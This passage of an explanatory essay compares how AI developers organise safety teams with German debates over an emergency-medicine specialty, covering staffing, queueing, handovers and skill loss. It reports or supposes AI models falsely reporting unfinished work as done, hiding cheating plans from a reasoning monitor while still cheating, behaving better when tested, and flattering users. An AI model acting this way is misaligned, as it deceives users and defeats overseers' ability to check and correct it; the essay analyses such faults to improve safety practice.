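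Microsoft has combined the two approaches since 2019. Its Office of Responsible AI writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI, while people in the product and engineering groups apply the rules to their own systems. The product groups employ many of these people and decide how much time they have for this work.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off what remained of a third group, its ethics and society team. The team, which had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's principles. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them into product groups and left seven. A manager told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Former members said that product staff often could not tell what the central office's principles meant for their own product, and that the team's job had been to show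 them. Microsoft said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. These accounts could both be true, because a company can add rule-writers and reviewers while losing the people who connect them with the engineers.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, keeps dedicated safety researchers in the same organisation as the people who train its Gemini models. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google's research division to the laboratory to bring them closer to where engineers build the models. By that August, Anca Dragan led a single safety and alignment organisation at the laboratory. One part worked on the safety training of current Gemini models. Another, the AGI Safety and Alignment team, did longer-term research and tested models for dangerous abilities.

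This arrangement puts both kinds of work under a manager whose field is safety. That protects the long-term researchers from being absorbed into a product group, although they still need the company's computing power. It also gives the people who study future systems regular contact with colleagues who are responsible for how a current model behaves.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, but the company has still had separate teams for alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), testing models for dangerous abilities, and preventing misuse. Leike joined in May 2024, within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to lead work similar to what the Superalignment team had planned there. Anthropic also has an executive responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more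 capable models require.

A safety mission may help these teams get chips and attention, because their colleagues joined knowing that safety was part of the company's purpose. But Anthropic also earns money by releasing models, so its safety teams still have to compete with product plans. Neither company published a figure comparable to OpenAI's 2023 promise at the time, so a shortfall like the Superalignment team's would have been harder to detect at either.

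Developers that organise safety work differently have had similar failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, CTech noted reports of comparable behaviour by models from Anthropic, which is built around safety teams, and Meta, which has spread its former Responsible AI staff among product groups. Three incidents cannot show which arrangement has fewer failures, especially since a developer that monitors its models closely will find and report more of them. But they make it unlikely that any of the arrangements is enough to prevent such behaviour.

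### Counting safety staff

The published counts of safety staff measure different things, and the most detailed ones are several years old.

| People counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team at its break-up | May 2024 | about 25 |
| OpenAI staff working on AGI safety, by Kokotajlo's estimate | 2024 | about 30, falling to about 16 |
| Members of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | early 2026 | 7 |
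| Microsoft staff with responsible AI as a core part of their job | May 2023 | nearly 350 |
| Microsoft staff working on responsible AI full time | May 2023 | 129 |

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave both of the company's figures in the same statement, and the larger is nearly three times the smaller. Responsible AI is broader than the AGI safety Kokotajlo had in mind, since it also includes matters such as fairness and privacy, so we can't conclude from these counts that Microsoft had ten times as many safety staff as OpenAI. Kokotajlo's count also leaves out people working on the safety of OpenAI's current products, and he may have missed some who had moved to other teams.

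The size of a safety team also has to be compared with the size of the company. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 about a year later. Combined with Kokotajlo's estimates, that means AGI safety staff fell from about 4 per cent of employees to about 1 per cent. The dates don't match exactly, but that can't explain so large a fall. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team reported growing by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024. The team therefore nearly doubled, but its share of staff would have stayed the same if the rest of the laboratory had grown as fast.

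Safety work spread across teams is the hardest to count. An engineer who spends one day a week checking how a model is graded may count as a safety worker at one company but not at another. Counting hours would be fairer than counting people, but engineers or their managers would have to report the hours, and they may have reason to overstate them. Staff numbers may also become less informative as AI does more of the work. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A small team with plenty of computing power might then do more than a large team without it.

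## Access: who takes a problem that belongs to no team

Emergency specialists' main claim is that they can treat a patient before anyone knows what is wrong. The value of this ability to a hospital depends on how many patients arrive undiagnosed and who would see them otherwise. AI developers have a similar difficulty with faults whose cause nobody knows yet.

### Acting before the diagnosis

Hospitals organise their specialties mostly by organ or by type of treatment, but patients arrive with symptoms, such as shortness of breath, that may come from a failing heart, a chronic lung disease, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The treatments can conflict. For instance, a drug that removes fluid from the body helps a failing heart but can harm a dehydrated patient with pneumonia.

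The first doctor therefore starts with steps that don't depend on the cause, such as measuring oxygen and blood pressure, giving oxygen if the level is low, and ordering tests for whatever could kill the patient soonest. Once the results narrow down the cause, the doctor can choose a specialty. If the hospital requires that choice first, a dispatcher, receptionist or nurse has to make it, and that person knows less about the patient than anyone involved later.

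Any doctor who accepts every patient can take these first steps, and internists and anaesthetists already do in Germany's central emergency departments. The specialty adds something only if its training makes doctors better or faster at those steps. Tobias Tenenbaum, a delegate in the Berlin debate of May 2026, expected it would. According to Ärztekammer Berlin, he thought a sound first diagnosis by an emergency specialist could reduce the work of the other disciplines.

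### Do two-thirds of patients lack a clear symptom?

In the same debate, Ulrike von Arnim cited a study at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, and said that 66 per cent of cases lacked a clear leading symptom, which makes patients hard to assign. She added that the lack of a clear symptom contributed to a mortality of about 5 per cent in emergency departments.

Her figures match those in *Chief complaints in medical emergencies* (Mockel, Searle and colleagues, 2013), which described 34,333 patients at two Charité emergency departments. For each patient, the doctor had to record the main complaint as chest pain, breathlessness, abdominal pain, headache or "none of these symptoms". The last option accounted for 66 per cent. It would have included patients with a seizure or a suddenly paralysed arm, which are clear reasons to call a neurologist, so the figure doesn't measure how many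 patients had no clear complaint.

The mortality figure also needs correcting. The researchers found that 4.7 per cent of admitted patients died in hospital, but only 39.4 per cent of all patients were admitted, so less than 2 per cent of everyone who came died there. The results also don't link the deaths to unclear symptoms. Breathlessness was on the list, and 9.4 per cent of patients admitted with it died, twice the average for admitted patients. Only 0.9 per cent of those admitted with chest pain died.

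Other numbers in the study support von Arnim's argument better. About half of the patients admitted with chest pain had a dangerously reduced blood supply to the heart, so sending every such patient straight to a cardiologist would be right at least half the time. Breathlessness is a much poorer guide to the right specialty. Its two leading causes, a chronic lung disease and heart failure, belong to different specialties and together explained only a third of admissions for breathlessness. A clear symptom therefore doesn't always show which specialty should treat the patient.

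Other researchers have counted patients with "non-specific complaints", such as weakness or feeling generally unwell, and their results depend heavily on the definition. Arvig, Mogensen and colleagues (2022), in *Chief Complaints, Underlying Diagnoses, and Mortality in Adult, Non-trauma Emergency Department Visits*, put 19 per cent of 223,612 Danish visits in this group, more than in any other. *Elderly patients with non-specific complaints at the emergency department* reports only 4 per cent, although its patients were older, and finds that those in this group had a high risk of admission and of death within 30 days. It counted injuries, infections and dizziness, among others, separately. The woman on the kitchen floor might well have been counted as an injury because of her hip, and her confusion would not have appeared in the statistics.

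Many patients also leave the emergency department without a diagnosis that explains their symptoms. *Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?* covers American visits for chest pain, abdominal pain or headache. The share of these patients who left with such a diagnosis fell from 72 per cent in 1993 to 63 per cent in 2009. For the rest, the doctor had to decide what to do next without knowing the cause. Peter Rosen claimed this reasoning as the specialty's own, and it applies to far more people than those who arrive with vague complaints.

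### AI faults without an obvious owner

An AI model's behaviour can be as ambiguous as breathlessness. Suppose a model never switches off its activity log in testing, but a customer finds that it has done so in ordinary use. Training may have made the model behave better when there are signs of a test. Or the test may never have given it permission to change the log, so it could not have misbehaved. Or the customer may have told it to free up disk space, and it deleted the largest file, which was the log. The first explanation would cast doubt on all the model's other test results, while the last is an ordinary product fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon.

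Until somebody investigates, the evaluation staff have a clean test result, the product team has one odd complaint, and the post-training team has heard nothing. Each could reasonably carry on with other work. Somebody also has to decide how urgent the problem is before anyone knows its cause, as a doctor does with chest pain that could be a heart attack or a pulled muscle.

Deceptive behaviour is harder to assign to one team when it appears in several products. The same model may run both the coding assistant that reports unfinished work as done and a customer-service assistant that reports refunds it never issued. Each product team sees a few complaints and may change the instructions it gives the model. Only someone who receives the complaints from both products is likely to suspect that the model's training is the cause.

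The cause of a problem in an AI product may even lie in another company, whereas a patient brings both the symptom and its cause to the hospital. A developer of a general-purpose model often has no access to data from the businesses that build applications on it, and those businesses know little about how the developer designed the model. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) discusses research that uses the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on what each party can see.

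### Who picks up unowned problems

In early interviews, people doing responsible-AI work described something close to the old emergency rota. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found in 2021 that companies mostly reacted to outside pressure and that practitioners struggled with a lack of accountability. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues described "ethics entrepreneurs", employees who had to persuade product teams to take up ethical problems and took personal risks by raising them. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees depended on.

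Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of such work, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual advocates usually took up problems on their own initiative. Developers found biases in their systems "by happenstance", and some fairness checks began as conversations at the water cooler. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs and regular procedures. Some companies now include documenting model tests in employees' performance targets, which has kept people doing this laborious work.

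That last finding matters for distributed safety work, because the American rota failed partly because it lacked such rewards. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to go beyond their formal roles to keep the work going, which contributed to burnout, and some of their colleagues avoided it altogether. A company may therefore appear to have no unowned problems because a few conscientious people keep taking them on, and discover those problems when those people leave.

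Most of this evidence comes from interviews, with an average of 27 people per study, and most of the systems studied used older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work may produce different problems.

Those companies' published safety frameworks give some indication of who is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from AI and other high-risk industries. Only Microsoft's explicitly named the people who own each risk. No developer described a central group coordinating all its work on AI risks. These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a low score may still have someone who takes such problems. But an engineer with an unexplained fault could not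 use most of the documents to find out whom to tell.

### A test with teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on different ways of assigning responsibility, with AI models in place of employees. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose these numbers so that no program could do both. In some runs, a single AI agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent assigned one part to each of eight coding agents.

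The teams' programs were less safe than those built by single agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis patients 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. With two of the weaker models, the difference was 5 points or less. Each agent in a team had done its own part, and nobody had the job of checking the whole program. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients.

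The researchers then tried telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having the agents review each other's work. Neither remedy closed the gap. Naming one of the eight agents as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of patients caught by an average of 26 points across the five models. Adding a written safety specification brought the improvement to 32 points, which made these teams at least as cautious as an agent working alone.

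The scores partly measure caution, since a program that treats everybody catches every case, but at great expense. The results were also weaker in a second task, a program that recommends news articles. There, a safety lead alone made almost no difference, and only a safety lead combined with a written specification helped reliably. And AI agents have no careers, friendships or fear of embarrassment, all of which affect whether an employee speaks up. The sepsis result still counts against the simplest form of distributed safety work, in which management announces that safety is everyone's responsibility and does nothing more. It is much weaker evidence for a separate department, because the successful safety lead was one of the coders.

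### What a shared queue saves

A named owner can still be too busy to look at the problem. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps show when a company should give each team its own reviewer and when it should pool reviewers in one group. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose five product teams each have one safety reviewer. Each team sends its reviewer 0.8 requests a day on average, at random times. A review takes one day on average, though some take an hour and others most of a week. The standard model for this is called M/M/1, where the two Ms stand for random arrivals and random review times, and the 1 for a single reviewer. If λ is the number of requests arriving per day and μ is the number a reviewer can finish per day, the average wait before a review starts is:

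W = λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) = 0.8 / (1 × 0.2) = 4 days

The wait equals the share of time the reviewer is busy (0.8) divided by the reviewer's spare capacity (0.2 reviews a day). It is long because unused time on a quiet day can't be saved for a busy one. One reviewer may have nothing to do while another has six requests waiting.

Now suppose the five work as generalists and take requests from a single queue. A request waits only if all five are busy, and the Erlang C formula gives the probability of that. Let n be the number of reviewers, Λ the total number of requests per day, and a = Λ/μ the number of reviewers needed just to keep up. The notation n! means n multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1.

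T = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a)

P = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + T)

W = P / (nμ − Λ)

With five reviewers and four requests a day, T is 42.7 and the other terms in the second line add up to 34.3, so the probability of having to wait, P, is 42.7/77, or 0.55. Dividing P by the group's spare capacity of one review a day gives an average wait of 0.55 days. The wait has fallen by 86 per cent, although nobody works faster.

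Generalists may be slower, however, because each of them has to understand five products instead of one.

| Arrangement | Average length of a review | Average wait before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate specialists | 1 day | 4 days |
| Five pooled generalists, equally fast | 1 day | 0.55 days |
| Five pooled generalists, 10 per cent slower | 1.1 days | 1.3 days |
| Five pooled generalists, 20 per cent slower | 1.2 days | 5.4 days |

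Pooling helps while generalists are nearly as fast as specialists, but the advantage disappears when they are between 18 and 19 per cent slower. At 25 per cent slower, they could only just finish four reviews a day, and the queue would grow without limit.

How close generalists must come to specialists' speed depends on how busy everyone is. If each team sent only 0.5 requests a day, requests would wait an average of one day for separate specialists, but only about 0.14 days for generalists who were 20 per cent slower. Slower generalists can therefore shorten the wait at a company whose reviewers have some slack, but not at one that keeps them busy nearly all the time.

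So far the example has assumed that every request goes to the right specialist, but nobody can guarantee that when the cause is unknown. Suppose that in one review in ten, the specialist discovers that the problem belongs to another team, and the request joins that team's queue. Each specialist then receives 0.89 requests a day instead of 0.8, and the average wait for each review doubles to 8 days. A few wrong guesses delay everyone, including people whose requests went to the right place. Generalists avoid this only if they can finish most reviews themselves.

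Pooling also works less well when all the teams are busy at once. If five products move to a new model in the same week, no reviewer is free to help the others. Hospitals have the same problem in a flu epidemic, which they can't schedule, but a developer could stagger its releases.

The five in the calculation could be engineers taking turns at a shared desk, without a safety department or a certificate, as long as they are quick enough. The American rota also pooled its doctors, but many of them lacked the skills for the work. The hospital evidence doesn't show how slow generalists would be at an AI company, because emergency specialists shortened waiting times in some measurements and lengthened them in others.

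### Problems that nobody reports

Most emergency patients come because they are in pain or because somebody has found them collapsed, but users deceived by an AI model have no reason to complain while the deception works. Developers do hear about some faults without looking for them, and Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly keep records of the incidents users report. Other faults are found only if somebody looks, so a short queue of faults may mean either that the models are safe or that nobody is looking.

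People with other jobs seem to do little of this looking. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes a survey of product managers who worked with generative AI amid what it calls "diffused responsibility". About 80 per cent had adopted at least one responsible practice, most often protecting private data (46.9 per cent) or taking a training course (42.6 per cent). Only 14.2 per cent had done adversarial testing, or trying to make a system misbehave. The managers preferred steps they could take alone and at little risk to themselves.

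The AI agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' study searched even less. In the news task, the harm was a list of recommendations full of misinformation, which any agent could have seen by running the finished program. On average across the five models, at least one agent noticed it in only 7 per cent of the ordinary teams' runs, and with Mythos Preview none ever did.

Developers' written plans have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the 12 companies near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks, because the plans concentrate on well-known dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. Nine of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on having a process to identify new kinds of risk after release.

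Medicine keeps screening separate from emergency care. Screening programmes invite people who feel well and have their own staff and appointments, so a crowded emergency department doesn't use up the time set aside for mammograms. An AI developer that copied only the emergency department would have a good place to bring known faults but nobody assigned to look for others.

Five pooled reviewers are too few to handle requests and also keep one person searching for undiscovered faults. Requests occupy four of them on average. If the company permanently assigned the fifth to searching, the other four would receive an average of four requests a day and could finish at most four, so the backlog would keep growing. Managers would then be tempted to call the searcher back, because colleagues complain about late reviews but not about faults nobody has found. A company that wants both jobs done needs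 a sixth reviewer and a rule against assigning that person to requests.

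## Continuity: what is lost when work passes between teams

Emergency doctors accept every patient, so they have to hand some over to other teams. An emergency specialist might relieve the pain of the woman from the kitchen floor, scan her head and find the broken hip, but an orthopaedic surgeon has to repair it. The separate emergency department adds a handover. If she had gone straight to the surgeons, one department would have examined her, operated and sent her home, though it might have paid less attention to her confusion.

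### Between the emergency department and the ward

That handover has to transfer both information and accountability, as *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out, and either can fail without the other. Suppose the daughter mentions that her mother started a new sleeping tablet last week. If the emergency doctor passes on only "confused, brain scan normal", the surgeons may keep giving her the tablet, even though everyone agrees that she is their patient. Now suppose a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and everyone knows about it. The surgeons may want the internists to treat that first, while the internists may reply that a broken hip belongs on a surgical ward, leaving her with no ward that has accepted her.

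A ward may accept a patient but have no free bed. She then waits on a trolley, cared for by staff whose main job is to see the next arrival. The emergency doctor may also never learn how the case ended. If the ward finds two days later that a tablet caused her confusion, the doctor who missed it won't know to ask about tablets next time unless somebody tells them. The Berlin working group listed the lack of long-term contact with patients as a drawback of the specialty, although Ärztekammer Berlin records it as a strain on doctors rather than a gap in their learning.

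### The surgeons' objection

The surgeons objected to the emergency medicine specialty mainly because of this handover. Their association, BDC, wrote in a letter of 15 May 2026 that emergency patients should continue to go directly to the specialty their illness requires. The anaesthetists' associations, BDA and DGAI, agreed, and argued that emergency doctors who come from an established specialty have a direct connection to the departments that continue the treatment.

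One respondent to the Berlin survey said that an internist with the additional qualification can assess everybody, and can also finish treating the patients whose problems turn out to be internal medicine. The respondent expected a pure emergency specialist to improve only the first few minutes, and then to call in so many colleagues that anyone with a serious problem would wait longer. But other respondents complained that inexperienced trainees from different specialties keep calling each other in for advice, and expected emergency specialists to end both this and the squabbling over patients. The survey did not count consultations, so it can't show who was right.

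The surgeons' argument is weaker than it looks, because German hospitals with a central emergency department already hand patients over to wards every day. Doctors with the additional qualification, which the surgeons recommend in their letter, also hand patients over. A specialty would add a handover only for patients whose emergency doctor would otherwise have come from the right field and had time to keep treating them. Half of the survey's respondents were internists, so a patient with pneumonia would have a fair chance of seeing a doctor from the right field. Only about one in ten was an orthopaedic surgeon, so the woman with the broken hip would probably change doctors anyway.

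A department also loses continuity when its own staff keep changing. When the short-term colleagues Ulrike von Arnim complained about left, they took with them what they had learned about the hospital, such as which ward accepts confused patients with fractures. She still told the delegates that emergency departments could not do without the other specialties' input (Ärztekammer Berlin, 2026). A permanent employee can preserve some of this knowledge without being a specialist, or even a doctor. *Physician Assistants* (Hamberger, 2026) describes Emily Kaiser, who examines patients and stitches wounds under doctors' supervision in a Berlin emergency department. A surgeon at her hospital said she provided continuity because she was "always there".

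### What a structured handover achieves

The best evidence on improving handovers comes from children's wards. Amy Starmer and her team developed I-PASS, a memory aid for the doctor who hands over. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (what might go wrong and what to do if it does) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial of I-PASS at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, with 10,740 admissions. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then recorded errors again during the same months of the following year. The programme also included a workshop and practice sessions for residents, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback.

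Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as we would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. The new handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The trial had no comparison hospitals, and the nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started. Two doctors who did not know this then judged each suspected error, but they initially agreed only 70 per cent of the time. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Without one hospital, where the error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8, the overall fall in errors would be about 17 per cent instead of 23.

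Clearer handovers don't always make patients measurably healthier. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that orthopaedic handovers were still more complete 18 months after the intervention, but rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots did not differ significantly.

In the children's hospitals, residents were handing patients to colleagues on the same ward. A doctor might give the handover one evening and receive it the next, and it was clear which department was responsible for the child. Emergency doctors and surgeons don't have that relationship. I-PASS could reduce the information lost between them, but it would not make reluctant surgeons accept a patient.

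### Deaths among patients who wait for a bed

Delay may do more harm than missing information. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022) covers every major emergency department in England from April 2016 to March 2018. Of 5.2 million admitted patients, 433,962 died within 30 days. The researchers compared the actual number of deaths with the number expected from the patients' age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation and time of arrival, and how crowded the department was. Mortality rose steadily as the time from arrival to admission increased from five hours to 12, where the reliable data ended. The researchers estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours.

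The researchers could not adjust for how ill the patients were. *JC*, an appraisal on the St Emlyn's blog for emergency doctors, points out that the sickest patients often stay longer because they need more treatment in the department or are waiting for a scarce high-dependency bed. Many of them might have died however quickly they reached a ward. The appraisal also notes that the rise in deaths begins just after four hours, which was the national target for leaving the department. Crowding and late treatment don't explain that timing well, but staff may give patients lower priority once the target has passed. The researchers also measured time from arrival, so their figures combine the emergency department's own work with the wait for a ward.

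Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) measured the wait for a ward bed separately. In their study of medical rather than surgical admissions, patients spent an average of 3.5 hours in the department before doctors decided to admit them, then another 6.2 hours waiting for a bed. The researchers calculated one extra death for every 69 patients who waited more than four hours after that decision. At that rate, a hospital with 12,000 such admissions a year, where 56 per cent of patients wait that long, would have about 97 extra deaths a year.

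They also found that each hour of waiting was associated with 2.15 more hours on the ward, and concluded that waiting is both a cause and a result of the bed shortage. They estimated that a hospital could clear a backlog of 20 patients by admitting one extra patient a day for about three weeks, and that stays would then become shorter. Stays would shorten only if the waiting itself delays recovery. If frail patients both wait longer and recover more slowly, clearing the backlog would free fewer beds than the researchers expect.

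The two explanations are hardest to separate for patients like the woman on the kitchen floor. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* reports on 6,170 older people. Those who waited more than four hours for the orthopaedic ward had 44 per cent higher mortality within 30 days, after adjustment for other illnesses, mobility and mental state, among other things. Patients who did badly on a short test of memory and orientation were more likely to wait. The researchers adjusted for the test score, but it captures only part of what is wrong with a confused patient.

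Long waits probably do some harm, though one death for every 82 or 69 patients may well be too high an estimate. None of this shows that a specialty would lengthen the waits, because an internist with the additional qualification also needs a free bed to admit a patient.

### From a failed test to a changed model

A safety finding in AI development also passes between teams, usually from the evaluators to the people who train the model, and then back for a new test. Suppose evaluators test the coding assistant that reports finishing work it hasn't done, and find three false reports in 200 tasks. The numbers are invented, but a rate this low is hard for the next team to work with.

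The post-training team first has to reproduce the fault. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the fault may not appear even if the evaluators were right. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, the chance of seeing no false report in 50 runs is:

0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47

The team would have a nearly even chance of concluding there was no fault. It would need about 200 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false report. It would also need to know which model version, instructions and tools the evaluators used, because a small difference in any of them could make the fault disappear.

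The team then looks for the cause. If the grader gave full marks to any report that sounded complete, the team can make it compare each report with the files, remove misleading examples from the training data and train the model again. The team could also take a shortcut, such as adding an instruction never to claim that unfinished work is done, or training the model on the evaluators' own tasks. Either shortcut might remove all three false reports but leave the model just as unreliable on other tasks.

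In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a correction can hide a fault. They were training a model on programming tasks and used a second model to check its written reasoning for plans to cheat, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised the first model for such plans, it learned to leave them out of its reasoning and often kept cheating. Someone who counted only the suspicious plans would have thought the correction had worked. A sound retest therefore uses tasks that were not used in the correction, and checks what the model did as well as what it wrote.

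### Testing near release or from the start

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fault that the company found too late. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had done well in tests before release, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and released the update anyway. Within days it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version.

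OpenAI traced the problem to the update's training, which combined several changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the flattery in check. The testers had noticed the behaviour and the trainers knew about the new reward, but OpenAI had no routine for connecting the two. A safety researcher present when engineers added the ratings might have asked whether people reward flattery and written a test for it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the account comes from OpenAI itself.

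Anthropic caught a different fault earlier. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report from May 2025 on the model's abilities and tests, explains that evaluators examined several versions during training. One version referred to details from fictional scenarios that Anthropic had used in research on deceptive models. Anthropic had published transcripts of those experiments, which then ended up in the pre-training data. Because training was still under way, Anthropic could correct later versions before release.

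Developers save copies of a model as they train it, which helps even a team that arrives late. If the last of 16 copies has a fault, the team can test a copy from the middle, rule out half of the range, and repeat. This finds the first faulty copy in four tests, as long as the fault doesn't come and go. The engineers then have to examine only the changes made just before that copy. But a team that starts a week before release may have no time to retrain the model once it knows the cause, so it is more likely to settle for adding an instruction or a filter.

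Early testing also has drawbacks. Evaluators who spend months beside the trainers may come to share their assumptions. Trainers who see the same test results every week tend to keep the changes that score well, whether or not the model has improved in other ways. A developer that tests from the start still needs to reserve some tests, preferably for people who had no part in the training.

### Which remedies transfer

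I-PASS would fit a report on a faulty model with few changes.

| Part of I-PASS | For a patient | For a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How likely the patient is to get worse tonight | How often the fault occurs and how much harm it could do |
| Patient summary | History, findings and treatment so far | Model version, instructions, tools and number of runs |
| Action list | Tests and treatments still due | Who will reproduce the fault, and by when |
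| Situation awareness | What to do if the fever returns | What to do if the fault survives retraining |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The training team makes the fault happen again |

Synthesis by the receiver could work better in AI development than in a hospital, because the receiving team can reproduce the fault, which proves more than repeating a description of it. A developer can also copy the model so that evaluators and trainers can examine it at the same time. Two wards can't do this with a patient. If the evaluators keep the case open until they retest the model, they learn the outcome, which emergency doctors often don't.

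A handover form helps less when teams dispute who is responsible. The residents in the I-PASS trial all gave and received handovers, so each had a reason to give colleagues the kind of handover they wanted to receive. AI evaluators and trainers have less of this shared incentive because faults mostly pass from evaluators to trainers, often as extra work shortly before a release. Keeping a case open makes the fault hard to lose track of, but the work is still easy to postpone unless somebody can delay the release because of it.

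The proposed solution to bed shortages applies least well to AI development. Howlett and colleagues argue that it is much safer for 20 wards to take one extra patient each than for one department to hold all 20. A developer can't spread a fault in the model's rewards across product teams in the same way, because each team could add only its own instruction or filter. Fixing the fault has to wait until the post-training team has the time and computing power to retrain the model. A developer could reserve some of both in every training schedule, much as a hospital might keep a bed empty for the next emergency.

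## Disconnection: whether specialists and everyone else lose skills

A bad handover harms one patient, but critics of a separate specialty also expect a slower harm, in which emergency specialists fall behind the fields they borrow from and other doctors forget how to treat emergencies. A hospital or an AI developer could suffer either loss without the other.

### Fritsche's argument

Lutz Fritsche, the board member responsible for medicine at a group of eight hospitals, made the case about the other doctors in the Berlin debate of May 2026. He granted that medicine was becoming more complex and that the answer everywhere had been to specialise, so the demand for emergency specialists was logical. As Ärztekammer Berlin reports it, he objected to a consequence that nobody intended:

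1. An emergency department can train only a limited number of doctors, and hospitals can't raise that number at will.
2. Trainees in the new specialty would take some of the places.
3. Trainees in other fields would learn emergency care only on paper, or not at all.
4. Skill in emergencies would decline in all those fields, and the need for emergency specialists would grow.
5. Patients who became emergencies on a ward or in a doctor's practice would get worse care.

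Here is an invented example of the first three steps. Suppose a department has 12 training posts and fills them with doctors who each stay six months, so 24 doctors pass through each year. If emergency trainees take six of the posts and keep them for several years, only 12 doctors from other fields can come each year. Eventually, half as many doctors on the surgical and medical wards will have worked in the emergency department. Ward doctors will then call the emergency specialists more often, which will make the specialty look more necessary.

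### The delegates' replies

Wulf Pankow and others in his group asked why a specialty should threaten other doctors' training more than the additional qualification already did. One possible reason is that doctors working towards the additional qualification are already specialists and need two years in the department, while trainees in a five-year specialty would compete directly with other trainees, and for longer. But Berlin had offered the additional qualification for a decade, and Ulrike von Arnim's complaint about colleagues who left after six months suggests that the qualification had not driven out short-term trainees.

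Katharina Thiede, another supporter, said Fritsche was confusing specialisation with qualification. She thought every field would benefit if emergency department doctors were properly trained for their work. Fritsche had also warned that doctors in private practice might lose the formal right to treat emergencies, and Matthias Marschner replied that they treated hardly any.

In July, before the delegates voted the specialty down, Eva Müller-Dannecker answered the third step. Berliner Ärzt:innen reports her saying that trainees from other fields would continue to rotate through emergency departments. That depends on whether hospitals add posts for trainees in the new specialty or convert existing ones. The Berlin working group listed the need for extra staff as a drawback of the specialty, but if hospitals did hire them, Fritsche's argument would be much weaker. Thomas Werner, who chaired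 the group, doubted that hospitals would hire more staff, and he shared Fritsche's fear that other doctors would lose their emergency skills.

One doctor who answered the chamber's survey said that trainees who have spent six months in the emergency department take what they learned back to the wards and are better at judging which patients are in danger. The same doctor thought that people learn acute care quickly at first and then improve much more slowly. If so, the wards gain more when 24 doctors spend six months in the department than when a few spend years there, although the department itself needs people who stay.

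Neither side gave figures for the loss of skill. American specialists had the same worry in 1977, when their boards asked how their own residents could still train in emergency departments. A proper test would compare how well ward doctors recognised and treated patients who suddenly got worse, before and after a country introduced the specialty.

### Depth, and the example of intubation

The German anaesthetists were more concerned about the specialists themselves. In their joint statement, BDA and DGAI argue that a new field cannot replace the depth of the existing ones. An emergency doctor with the additional qualification is fully trained in an established specialty and, they say, keeps building emergency skills on that training. They argue that a separate specialty would break this link between emergency work and the established specialties. The Berlin working group also expected that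 doctors who had to cover so many fields would know none of them in detail.

However, the depth that the anaesthetists describe is in a single field. An anaesthetist knows a great deal about breathing and much less about broken wrists. Half of the doctors in the Berlin survey were internists, so even under the present system, a patient who stops breathing in a German emergency department may not see an anaesthetist first.

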